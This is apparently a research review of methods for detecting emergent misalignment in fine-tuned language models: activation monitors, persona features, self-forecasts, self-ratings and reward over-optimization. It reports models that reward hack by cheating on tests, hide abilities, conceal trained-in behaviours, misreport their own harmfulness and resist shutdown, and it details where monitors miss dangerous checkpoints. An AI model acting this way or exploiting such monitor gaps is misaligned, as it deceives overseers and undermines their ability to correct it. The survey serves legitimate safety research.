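When the monitor was calibrated on insecure code, reckless sports stories and other data, but no bad advice, it still caught over 92% of the dangerous checkpoints from bad advice. After the researchers also removed the sports stories, it missed every dangerous checkpoint in three of the four models.

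Much of this happens because a random forest can't predict a value higher than those it was trained on. Without the sports stories, Qwen and Gemma had no calibration checkpoints above 6%, so their monitors could not predict more than 6%. Llama had three checkpoints above that level. Mistral still had 65, because other datasets had made it misaligned, and its monitor missed only 1.9%. A developer whose earlier runs all went well therefore can't calibrate this monitor without deliberately training some models to misbehave.

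A monitor that works on one new model can fail on the next. When calibrated on four smaller models, a monitor caught every dangerous checkpoint in the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 but none of the 55 in Qwen, a model of the same size. A linear regression, which can predict values outside the range of its calibration data, missed 34.5% of Qwen's dangerous checkpoints. Calibrating on Qwen's own runs restored most of the lost performance, but this approach requires judged answers for each new model.

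When the setup changed, the monitor's ranking of checkpoints often stayed more reliable than its threshold. With reworded instructions, AUROC was still 0.984. With full fine-tuning, it was 0.931, but the monitor missed more than a fifth of dangerous checkpoints. The drift levelled off within ten steps of full fine-tuning but built up over about 60 steps of LoRA training, and the monitor's predictions for full fine-tuning were too low. Lowering the threshold to 3.5% would have cut the misses to 8.9%, but the researchers needed judged answers to find that value.

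Longer training can also cause false alarms because harmless drift builds up. Over 626 steps of training on ordinary instructions, an alarm based only on drift along the main axis flagged about 69% of checkpoints, although none of the models became dangerous. The researchers fixed this by adding a long harmless run to the calibration data and including the step number and the drift per step in the regression. The new alarm caught every dangerous checkpoint in long runs on financial advice and flagged at most 2.8% of the harmless ones. Alarms that combined the step number with all seven traits worked less well, and one flagged 95% of Llama's harmless checkpoints.

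The monitor fails more severely on models that are already misaligned when a run begins, probably because it measures change and a model that stays misaligned hardly changes. Recalibrating it on such runs did not solve the problem. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if its share of misaligned answers exceeded a set threshold. At any threshold up to 15%, the recalibrated monitor flagged every checkpoint. Even at 22%, it missed 21% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 10% of safe ones.

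### A toxic persona in GPT-4o

Choosing traits in advance limits what a monitor can find. Sparse autoencoders, which Bhalla and colleagues used to search preference data, offer a way around this. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes the two parts of such a network. An encoder turns an activation **h** into a list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and a decoder uses the strengths to rebuild the activation:

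**h** ≈ **b** + z₁**d**₁ + z₂**d**₂ + …

Here zᵢ is the strength of feature i, **d**ᵢ is its fixed direction, and **b** is a constant. People find out what a feature means by reading the texts in which it is strongest.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, allowing at most 64 active features per token. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance. They then ran 44 test prompts through the models before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the features by how much their activation rose on average across nine misaligned models.

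The team tested the top 1,000 features by steering, adding each feature's direction to a model's activations or subtracting it. They looked for features that made the original GPT-4o misaligned when added and made misaligned models behave better when subtracted. The strongest feature was tenth in the ranking. It activates on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play an uninhibited persona, so the team named it the toxic persona feature. Several of the other strong features concern sarcasm.

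The increase in the toxic persona feature separated all the misaligned models in this comparison from all the aligned ones. However, the researchers had selected the feature partly because it rose in nine of these models, so this is a weaker test than one on new datasets. They also report that comparing a single misaligned model with the original model is enough to find the same main features, which makes a chance result less likely.

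The team fine-tuned models on different mixtures of good and bad answers to find out whether the feature changes before behaviour does. With 5% bad answers, the feature had already risen substantially, but the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Mild misalignment appeared at 25% bad answers for health advice and 75% for code. The feature therefore responds to a smaller share of bad data than the test score does. Because each mixture was a separate fine-tuning run, the experiment doesn't show whether the feature also rises earlier within a run.

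It is also unclear whether an increase at 5% should count as a warning or a false alarm, since the model passed the test. One experiment suggests such increases can be meaningful. After fine-tuning on code that cheats on its unit tests, GPT-4o again scored 0% for misalignment, but it was more often deceptive and more willing to remove safety checks. Its toxic persona feature was also more active than in a version trained on honest code, though less active than in broadly misaligned models.

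The feature can also miss bad behaviour. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on human-written answers and code made it slightly incoherent after five to ten steps, and some of its answers were misaligned. One model trained on harmless Python functions advised a user to urinate on the lawn to assert dominance over a neighbour. The toxic persona feature barely rose in these models, so a developer who relied on it alone would have received no warning. Wang and colleagues regard this as a different effect from emergent misalignment, because good and bad human-written data had similar effects and the misaligned answers appeared alongside incoherence.

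### Persona features in open models

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search in four open models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, using sparse autoencoders published by others. It compared each misaligned model with a copy fine-tuned on correct answers from the same field, to cancel out features that merely respond to medicine or law. Activation of features related to jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation rose in all four models, while activation of features related to refusal and empathy fell.

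This supports the OpenAI team's explanation but also shows that the method needs a lot of human selection. Most of the 200 features that rose furthest had nothing to do with alignment, and some only reflected how a conversation was laid out. The researchers read the feature descriptions and picked about 30 per model by hand. A fifth of these caused misalignment when added to an aligned model. Adding one of them to Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with 35% after the most harmful fine-tuning.

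How much a feature's activation increased did not predict how strongly the feature could steer the model. An alarm based on the features with the largest increases would therefore mostly track irrelevant ones. Vetter and colleagues used their features to change behaviour and trace its origins, so it is still unclear how well a single feature would classify new fine-tuning runs of open models.

### Readings that disagree with the answers

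*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) used the published code of Nghiem and colleagues to read the seven traits in Llama 3.1 8B and the newer Qwen3.5-9B. Kaplan fine-tuned both models on 6,000 medical answers and varied the share of harmful ones. To measure behaviour, Kaplan asked the models 30 questions, each in six wordings, about whether they would decline resources or powers that their task did not require. A judge model classified the replies.

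Kaplan tested Qwen3.5-9B with and without written reasoning before its answers. The table compares the model's power-seeking reading with its behaviour. The reading is a percentage of the shift between the models trained on all-correct and all-harmful advice. The other columns show the change in the share of aligned answers, in percentage points, compared with the model trained on correct advice.

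| Harmful share of training data | Power-seeking reading | Aligned answers, reasoning off | Aligned answers, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | −4.7 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 49% | −15.0 | −0.9 |
| 75% | 71% | −30.4 | −1.2 |
| 90% | 94% | −36.1 | −8.7 |
| 100% | 100% | −42.9 | −12.1 |

The reading followed the behaviour closely when the model answered directly. With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful advice behaved indistinguishably from the one trained on correct advice. Even 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the difference from 21 points to 5. An alarm based on the reading could therefore sound for a reasoning model that passes its behavioural tests. The developer may see this as a false alarm if the model will always reason before answering, but operators often shorten or switch off reasoning to save money, and the harmful behaviour can then appear.

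Kaplan also found that the readings respond strongly to harmless training. In Qwen, training on correct medical advice shifted the power-seeking reading, even though it did not make the model's answers to these questions less aligned. Training on entirely harmful advice shifted the reading only about 1.5 times as far. The extreme sports experiment had a similar result for Llama, where harmless training caused 72% as much drift as harmful training.

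Random variation makes small differences hard to interpret. Two runs on the same data with different seeds differed by up to about 20% of the full shift on some traits, whereas changing the sample of test prompts changed the result by only 1% to 3%. A developer who judged the precision of a reading only from variation across test prompts would be far too confident in it.

These findings are strong evidence against reading one trait and treating any increase as harmful. They are weaker evidence against the full monitor, because Kaplan did not fit a regression to all seven readings, and the pattern across traits is what separated harmful from harmless runs in the extreme sports test. Kaplan recommends comparing a run with a matched one on harmless data. This doubles the compute needed for training and requires a clean version of the data.

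### What people must supply

All the alarms based on activations or weights require access to the model's internals, so customers who use a model only through an online service can't run them. They also differ in how much human or machine judgement they need:

| Alarm | Needed to compute it | Needed to interpret it |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss, weight change or size of drift | No judgements | Calibration runs with judged outcomes to set a threshold |
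| Seven-trait monitor | A list of traits and written contrast pairs | Calibration runs with judged outcomes, including dangerous ones |
| Toxic persona feature | A trained sparse autoencoder and test prompts | Known misaligned models, judged steering tests and people to interpret features |

The toxic persona feature is the only one of these signals that researchers have measured in a large commercial model. They tested the seven-trait monitor only on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Training a large autoencoder takes a lot of compute, but it requires only unlabelled text, and developers can reuse the autoencoder for many fine-tuning runs.

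Wang and colleagues also tried to find the toxic persona feature without prompts chosen to provoke misalignment. They ranked features by how much their activation rose on the fine-tuning data, and the top 100 included the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features. A developer could thus find a warning sign without knowing which questions to ask the model. Someone would still have to read through the list and recognize the dangerous features, and the OpenAI team already knew that these models were misaligned.

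## Can a model predict or report its own generalization?

Activation alarms require a training run in progress and access to the model's internals. A developer who has neither can still put some of the planned training examples in a prompt, add an unrelated question, and see how the model answers. This relies on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt while its weights stay the same. If examples in a prompt changed behaviour in the same way as fine-tuning on them, the developer could preview the effects of a training run by generating only a few answers. The test would still need labels, because someone has to judge those answers.

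### Training examples in the prompt

The evidence on this test conflicts. In early experiments, emergent misalignment appeared after fine-tuning but not when the examples were only in the prompt. *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues, 2026) did find it with examples in the prompt, in models from four families (Gemini, Kimi-K2, Grok and Qwen). Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a related effect, in which harmless facts change a model's whole persona. Their examples were questions and answers about Hitler's life, such as where he was born, none of which identifies him by itself.

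| Examples in the prompt | Number | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow examples, four model families | 2 | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions begin to appear |
| Narrow examples, four model families | 16 | 1% to 24% of answers misaligned, depending on model and topic |
| Facts about Hitler, Llama 3.3 70B | About 6 | Half of the answers about name, birthplace and parents match Hitler |
| The Terminator as a killer, GPT-4.1 | 1 | About 44% of answers match the evil persona |
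| Facts about US presidents | 32 | 40% to 60% of answers relate to the president |
| German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names | Up to 90 | Essentially none |

Answers about a birthplace are a weak test of generalization because they are close to the examples. Llama's alignment score on five unrelated questions is better evidence. It fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100, but only from about 91 to 74 on a broader set of 38 questions.

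The failures in the last row matter most to a developer. In the original experiments, fine-tuning on outdated bird names made a model answer as if it were the nineteenth century. Few people reading the data would expect that, and the prompt test would have missed it.

Berczi and colleagues explain the pattern by assuming that fine-tuning and prompts act on the same scale:

log-odds of a persona = starting log-odds + shift from fine-tuning + shift from the prompt.

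Suppose a persona starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 and each example doubles the odds. Its probability is then 3% after five examples, about 50% after ten and 97% after fifteen, which resembles the sudden switch to Hitler. But this requires examples that point to a persona the model knows well from pretraining. Many texts describe Hitler or the Terminator, whereas a list of dishes or birds does not clearly suggest any speaker.

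Fine-tuning can also shift the odds further than a prompt can. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the Hitler facts, then put ordinary assistant answers in the prompt to counteract the fine-tuning. These answers recovered about 68% of the lost alignment when the model had been trained for two passes through the data, but only 14% after five passes.

Afonin and colleagues offer another explanation, that examples in a prompt create a conflict between staying safe and following the context. Telling the models to prioritize safety reduced misalignment, and telling them to prioritize the context increased it. Larger models were typically more susceptible, which may partly explain why later tests found an effect that earlier ones missed. If Afonin and colleagues are right, the prompt test partly measures how readily a model follows its context, which may have little to do with how it responds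 to training.

Prompting and fine-tuning may also change answers to different questions. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far each test prompt's activation was from the average for the training prompts before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on harmful data, answers to closer prompts were more evil, with an average Spearman correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness. That figure uses averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and the best layer for each model, so it overstates how well distance predicts a single answer. When they gave the model an evil persona through prompts instead, distance made no difference. They did not test putting training examples in the prompt, but the result is a reason to doubt that a prompt can show where fine-tuning will do harm.

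### Training a model to predict its own fine-tuning

If examples in the prompt are a poor preview of fine-tuning, a developer can try to train the model to make the preview more accurate. One such method, called Meta-SFT, works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on one domain, such as career advice, and record its answers to questions from another domain, such as finance.
2. Give the original model some of the career examples in its prompt, followed by one of the finance questions.
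3. Train the original model to give the answer that the fine-tuned copy gave.
4. Repeat this for many pairs of domains.

The main experiment used 100 domains of slightly harmful advice. The researchers paired 50 of them with each other to make 2,500 training pairs. They used the other 50 for testing, as the source of the examples, the questions, or both. A judge model scored the predicted answers and the fine-tuned copies' real answers for evilness from 0 to 100, and they measured the typical difference between the two scores.

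They compared the method with the untrained model and with two baselines that used real results. The first baseline used answers to questions from the right test domain, but the answers came from copies of the model fine-tuned on randomly chosen domains. It therefore reflected how much evil advice those questions tend to elicit, but not the effect of the particular training data. The second used copies fine-tuned on the right training data, but took their answers from randomly chosen test domains.

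With Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Base, the method did worse than both baselines. The choice of training data hardly affected the answers of a model this small, so there was little to predict. With the larger Qwen-3-4B-Base, the method beat the untrained model and both baselines in all three kinds of test.

Anyone who has seen a model trained on bad career advice give bad financial advice could guess that training on bad health advice will do the same, so this success is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers therefore tried the method on trivial preferences, and it also did well there with a 14-billion-parameter model. But these effects were somewhat predictable too. For example, a model trained to want to be an artist was more likely to handle stress with creative activities.

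They also tried and failed to reproduce several kinds of surprising generalization in models with up to 14 billion parameters, so they never tested the method on a truly surprising case. One example suggests that the method may not transfer well to new kinds of data. A model fine-tuned to use the former German names of Polish cities gave Poland as the country that suffers most from aggression and Germany as an aggressor. The untrained model, with the examples in its prompt, named Ukraine and Russia, while the trained predictor named Belgium and Montenegro.

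Each forecast needs only a prompt, but producing the 2,500 training pairs requires 50 completed fine-tuning runs, and testing on new training domains requires 50 more. These are calibration runs, although the predictor learns directly from the fine-tuned models' answers and needs no judge until the evaluation.

Training a model to predict its own behaviour can also change that behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that such training made models much better at predicting one of their own response tendencies, but also shifted that tendency. The Llama model shifted most, and its predictions partly described its behaviour before the training. A developer can avoid this problem by using the trained copy only to make predictions and fine-tuning the original model.

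### Forecasts from reading the data

A model can also read a dataset and estimate how likely fine-tuning on it is to cause a failure. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Forecasting* with over 5,000 questions. Each question was whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would make a failure such as sycophancy significantly more common, and by more than harmless training does. The test questions concerned the five strongest target models and datasets that the trained forecasters had not seen.

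| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The target model itself | 0.448 |
| Frontier models, prompted directly | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| Inkling, an open model, before training | 0.553 |
| Inkling, trained on the outcomes of earlier runs | 0.682 |
| Regression on four numbers | 0.801 |

The target models could not usefully predict their own behaviour after training, but they were also weaker than the other forecasters and may be worse at forecasting in general. For the regression, GPT-5 read each dataset, and a model rated how coherently the dataset pushed towards the failure in question and how broadly it pushed towards misbehaviour. The regression used these two ratings, along with how often the failure had appeared in earlier runs and how often the target model chose the misaligned answer before training.

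Given the same four numbers in its prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.785. Its probabilities were much worse, with a Brier score of 0.206 compared with 0.134 for the regression. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the failure appeared, 0 if not), so lower is better. About 22% of the test cases were failures, so always forecasting 22% would have scored better than GPT-5.6 Sol, at about 0.17.

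Chen and colleagues measured failures with multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect how models behave in free conversation. Fitting the regression also requires judged outcomes from earlier runs, which in this case used 12 weaker models.

Many of these datasets contain bad behaviour that a reader can recognize. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built a harder test in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. Their automated search found 6,575 small datasets that look ordinary but teach a model one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed. One consists of everyday questions and answers, but a model fine-tuned on it responds to criticism with repetitive apologies.

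The team asked 21 machine-learning researchers to read some of these datasets and pick a behaviour that each dataset would cause. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Random guessing scores this high because most datasets cause several of the eight behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time. In 57% of cases it picked the exact behaviour the search had aimed for, compared with 21% for the researchers and 12.5% for random guessing.

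Much of the model's remaining success came from answering "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets in the study caused. A forecaster that always gave this answer would have beaten the human researchers. The exact-behaviour figures are better evidence of skill, and they suggest that models can often find patterns that experts miss, at least when choosing from a short list. Ye and colleagues propose training forecasters on the collection, which would supply the surprising cases that the Meta-SFT experiments lacked.

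### Asking a model how harmful it is

A developer can ask a fine-tuned model to rate itself. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then tried to realign each model by fine-tuning it on correct answers or secure code.

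To measure behaviour, they gave each model 320 provocative prompts, sampled ten answers to each, and kept the answer that a judge model scored as most harmful. For the self-ratings, they asked each model in four ways whether it was harmful. One indirect way was to have the model answer an unrelated question in one language if it was harmless and in another if it was harmful. They also asked which of two actions the model would prefer in hypothetical situations. The table shows averages over the three model sizes, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1.

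| Model | Judged harmfulness | Self-rated harmfulness | Harmful intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, misaligned | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Trivia, realigned | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Code, misaligned | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Code, realigned | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.05 |

The original models scored close to zero on all three measures. Across 15 model versions, the Spearman correlation with judged harmfulness was 0.79 for self-ratings and 0.90 for stated intentions. Using this signal requires only comparing a model's ratings with its ratings before training, without judged answers or access to the model's internals.

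But realignment changed the self-ratings much more than it changed the behaviour. In the trivia models, self-rated harmfulness fell about four fifths of the way back to its original level, while judged harmfulness fell less than halfway. The realigned trivia models were on average slightly more harmful than the misaligned code models, yet they rated themselves far less harmful. Most of this gap came from the two smaller models, while the full-sized trivia model's judged harmfulness fell to 0.18.

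A model's self-rating can be accurate even if the model hasn't examined itself. A model that has learned to play a malicious character may call itself harmful because such a character would. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on six harmful datasets and asked each version whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI system. They found that the answer depended on the training data.

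After training on bad financial, medical or sports advice, the model chose the misaligned description 96% to 100% of the time. After training on insecure code, security advice or legal advice, it chose the aligned description every time. Yet when the version trained on insecure code answered each test question ten times, at least one answer was harmful for 65% of the questions. The figure was 97% for the version trained on security advice and 92% for the one trained on legal advice. The split was similar in Llama 3.1 70B.

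A question with only two possible answers therefore missed half of the harmful models. Graded ratings were more sensitive. The same three versions rated their misalignment at 0.28 to 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model. A developer would do better to look for a change in a graded rating than to ask a question with two possible answers, but would need judged outcomes to know how large a change is dangerous.

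### When a model has a reason to misreport

The models in these experiments had no incentive to hide their misalignment. Vaugrante and colleagues point out that a deceptive model could misreport even if it had accurate information about itself. Suppose self-ratings normally miss 20% of misaligned models. If a quarter of misaligned models always rate themselves harmless and the rest are missed at the usual rate, self-ratings will miss 40%. Earlier runs with honest models would not reveal this problem, and the additional models missed may be the most dangerous.

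Developers can make a model's self-ratings unreliable by repeatedly retraining it until it rates itself harmless. This selects for good ratings, and in the realigned trivia models, ratings improved much more than behaviour. A model could also adjust its answers if it recognizes the questions as a safety test. Forecasts could be distorted too, because a model could misstate the likely effects of a training run to avoid or encourage it.

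Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to make self-reports harder to suppress. They fine-tuned about 600 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour, and trained a single set of LoRA weights that makes any of the copies describe what it has learned. They tested these weights on 56 models that other researchers had given a hidden behaviour and trained not to confess. An AI investigator with ten guesses per model found the behaviour 59% of the time using these weights and 53% of the time using the next best tool.

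The reports can also be wrong or incomplete. Two models that hid their abilities on tests reported hiding them 33% of the time, but comparable models without this behaviour also reported it 16% of the time. Another model had learned to exploit 52 biases in the system that scored its answers. It admitted to 16 of them with the tool and 2 without it, but never reported the general aim of getting high scores. These models had also learned their denials from training examples, and such denials may be easier to undo than concealment that a model works out for itself.

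Unintended side effects are closer to what most developers worry about. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) trained a similar tool on publicly available fine-tuned models, most of which were not built to misbehave. The tool could describe safety changes in models and categories of harm that were not in its training data. But to build the dataset, the team tested 213 models on 1,523 prompts and had a judge model score the more than 320,000 answers.

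## Do such signals work for preference training and reinforcement learning?

Most of the experiments so far trained models on fixed answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes new answers throughout the run, so a developer can't inspect them beforehand, and the outcome depends on what the scorer rewards. When the score should reflect human preferences, developers usually train a reward model, a language model that learns from pairs of answers in which somebody has marked the better one. It gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and predicts that people will prefer y₂ to y₁ with probability

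σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A lead of two points therefore means a predicted 88% chance that people prefer y₂.

Training moves the model towards high-scoring answers, including those that score highly only because of the reward model's errors. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn to always score longer answers higher, and training will then lengthen answers past the point where this helps. True quality rises and then falls, while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this reward over-optimization.

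### How far training can go

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to compare 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on these comparisons, then trained a language model against each one and tracked its score from the gold model.

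They plotted the gold score against the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model π has moved from the starting model π₀:

KL = average of log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] over answers y written by π.

Computing it takes only the two models' probabilities, so KL is a label-free signal. With d = √KL, the gold score followed the curve

R = d(α − β log d),

where R is 0 for the starting model. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), where R = βd. The gold score is back to zero when d is e times as large, which is about 7.4 times the KL at the peak.

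The table shows two invented runs with α = 1 and different values of β.

| KL | d | Gold score, β = 0.4 | Gold score, β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.0 | 3.0 |

The first run peaks at a KL of about 20 and the second at about 106. At a KL of 100, the first has lost more than half of its best gain, while the second is still improving slightly. A developer therefore can't tell from the KL alone which case applies. The difference between these runs is realistic, since Gao and colleagues found that α was nearly the same for all sizes of reward model, while β was smaller for larger ones.

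Finding α and β requires gold scores for the trained model's answers at several values of KL, and in practice these scores are human labels. The reward model's own score can't replace them. It kept growing roughly in proportion to d, and the researchers found no formula that fitted it well.

Once fitted, the curve can predict results beyond the data used to fit it. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. Gao and colleagues chose the curve for this method, R = d(α − βd), using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. A fitted curve may also apply to larger language models. With the same reward model, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL for models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, the only two sizes tested. The curve doesn't apply across methods, because RL needs much more KL than best-of-n sampling for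 the same improvement.

Developers often add a KL penalty to the reward. In these experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early, because the gold score still depended only on the KL reached. The researchers warn that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

The amount of preference data also matters. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) therefore treats the KL at the peak as a function of the number of comparisons. This means a KL limit that was safe with one dataset may be too high with a smaller one.

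Fresh labels during training should help. Suppose a developer stops k times at equal distances to collect new comparisons and train a new reward model. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score rises by βd log k. In the run with β = 0.4, four rounds would raise the score at a KL of 100 from 0.8 to 6.3. Gao and colleagues did not test this theoretical prediction.

DPO can also over-optimize, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL curve also fits DPO and similar methods, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. The paper measured performance by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers, so fitting the curve again required judgements. Projecting a preference dataset onto value directions can predict which traits DPO will change, but not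 when to stop training.

### Disagreement between reward models

Random errors in the reward model can't explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the reward is the true quality X plus independent noise Z, and both are normally distributed. Each extra point of reward then adds an average of Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)) points of true quality. With equal variances this is half a point, so quality rises more slowly than reward but doesn't fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to systematic errors that appear when answers leave the reward model's training distribution.

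If separately trained reward models make different errors there, their disagreement could act as a warning, much as disagreement between classifiers does. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested reward models on three tasks, including summaries of Reddit posts and helpful conversation. For each task and model size, they trained 25 copies, using five fine-tuning seeds for each of five pretraining runs. The copies had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points.

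The copies differed much more on the answers that training favours. When two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, their choices differed more than half the time. During RL on the summaries, the reward models' rankings of new answers agreed less and less, especially when the KL penalty was weak. A developer can measure this drop in agreement without new labels.

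Training against an ensemble, the average of five reward models, also gave better results than training against one. But Eisenstein and colleagues found that the five models shared some errors. In the preference data for helpful conversation, about 8% of answers were lists, and people did not prefer them. After RL against the ensemble, or against any one of three of the individual models, about half of the answers were lists. In summarization, training against the ensemble doubled the length of the summaries. When the reward was factual accuracy, the summaries instead became short and left out numbers.

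A simple model shows why disagreement misses these errors. Suppose the score from reward model i is the true quality plus a shared error b and an individual error eᵢ. If the individual errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1, their average over five models has a standard deviation of 0.45. Adding models doesn't reduce b, and b cancels out when we subtract one model's score from another's. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a more general result, that an ensemble with a shared bias converges to the model that training on the biased average would produce.

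Checking the result with another model can have the same problem. Eisenstein and colleagues first graded answers with a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons. They found more over-optimization when they used PaLM 2, a separate language model that had not seen those comparisons.

The researchers used the ensembles to improve the reward, not as an alarm, so we don't know the false negative and false positive rates for disagreement. Counting lists would have been a better alarm here. It needs no labels, but someone has to think of counting lists first, and Eisenstein and colleagues found these patterns by inspecting the outputs.

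### Answers unlike those of the starting model

A signal based on the reward model's internal representation could detect unusual answers without anyone specifying what makes them unusual. *InfoRM* (2024) trains a reward model with an encoder that compresses each answer into a small vector and a decoder that predicts the reward from that vector. Training rewards the encoder for keeping information that predicts human preferences and penalizes it for keeping anything else. This hardly changed accuracy on familiar comparisons but raised it from 40.6% to 46.9% on questions that test truthfulness.

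The method's warning signal is the cluster separation index, which takes three steps:

1. Encode answers from the starting model and from the model in training, and group the latter into clusters.
2. Measure the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest answer from the starting model.
3. Multiply each distance by the number of answers in the cluster, and add up the results.

If 90 answers form a cluster at a distance of 0.2 and another 10 form a cluster at a distance of 5, the index is 90 × 0.2 + 10 × 5 = 68. Most of that comes from the small, distant cluster. A sudden rise in the index during training suggests that the model has found a new way to get high scores.

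A follow-up, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), measures each answer's Mahalanobis distance from the starting model's answers:

√((**z** − **μ**)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (**z** − **μ**)),

where **z** is the answer's vector and **μ** and Σ are the mean and covariance of the starting model's vectors. This counts a deviation as large if the starting model's answers vary little in that direction. Suppose they have a standard deviation of 2 along one axis and 0.5 along another, with no correlation. A deviation of 2 along the first axis gives a distance of 1, and the same deviation along the second gives a distance of 4.

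Answers that exploited the reward model formed a separate group, with much larger distances than the starting model's answers or the trained model's normal ones. GPT-4 identified the exploiting answers, so the test relied on its judgements, but computing the distance for new answers doesn't require any.

Distance works as a warning only if bad answers are unusual in ways the encoder preserves. The encoder learns from the same kind of comparisons as an ordinary reward model and is designed to discard information that does not predict preferences, so it could discard the feature that makes an answer harmful. A good answer can also be far from anything the starting model wrote, since training is meant to improve on that model.

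### Reward hacking and hidden misalignment

For programming and mathematics, developers often replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer. An ensemble of reward models doesn't help there, but the model being trained can still reward hack, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task. For example, it can make the test program skip the difficult tests.

Models that learn to cheat on tests in programming tasks, a form of reward hacking, can also become misaligned more broadly. When MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave such models safety training on chat prompts, the models looked aligned in chat but remained misaligned in agentic tasks, so a developer who tested only chat would have wrongly concluded that the training had worked.

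Most of the signals in earlier experiments would probably have missed this. An estimator based on confidence or agreement extrapolates from familiar results, and the familiar chat results were good. KL would show that the model had changed, but useful training also changes a model. The seven-trait monitor fails on models that are already misaligned when a run begins, as these were when safety training began. Self-ratings are also doubtful, because realigning models improved their self-ratings much more than their behaviour.

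The toxic persona feature is more promising, because it was more active in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on tests but passed the misalignment questions. A developer could compare the feature's activity before the reward hacking and after the safety training, on both agentic and chat prompts. We don't know whether it would have stayed highly active, and a small set of judged agentic tasks would have tested for misalignment more directly.

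Researchers outside the large companies can now study such cases. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* closely follows the original experiment, using programming-contest problems with deliberate loopholes. It also releases three other programming environments with the same loopholes, which would make a good test for label-free signals.

### Does the model follow its grader?

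A model can behave well during training because it has learned to do what its developers intend, or because it has learned to do whatever the grader rewards. Both tendencies produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking. It differs from reward hacking, since a model may skip difficult tests from habit without representing the grader at all, and a reward-seeking model may behave well whenever it predicts that the grader will reward good behaviour.

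To tell the two apart, the researchers change what the model believes about its grader:

1. Write articles, textbook passages and other documents which imply that the grader prefers one behaviour and another authority, such as the user, prefers the opposite. In one case, the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, and the user prefers ordinary loops.
2. Write a matching set of documents with the preferences reversed.
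3. Fine-tune one copy of the model on each set.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often they show the behaviour.

The companion article, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the grader gap for a behaviour f as

rate of f when the grader prefers f and the other authority opposes it − rate of f when their preferences are reversed.

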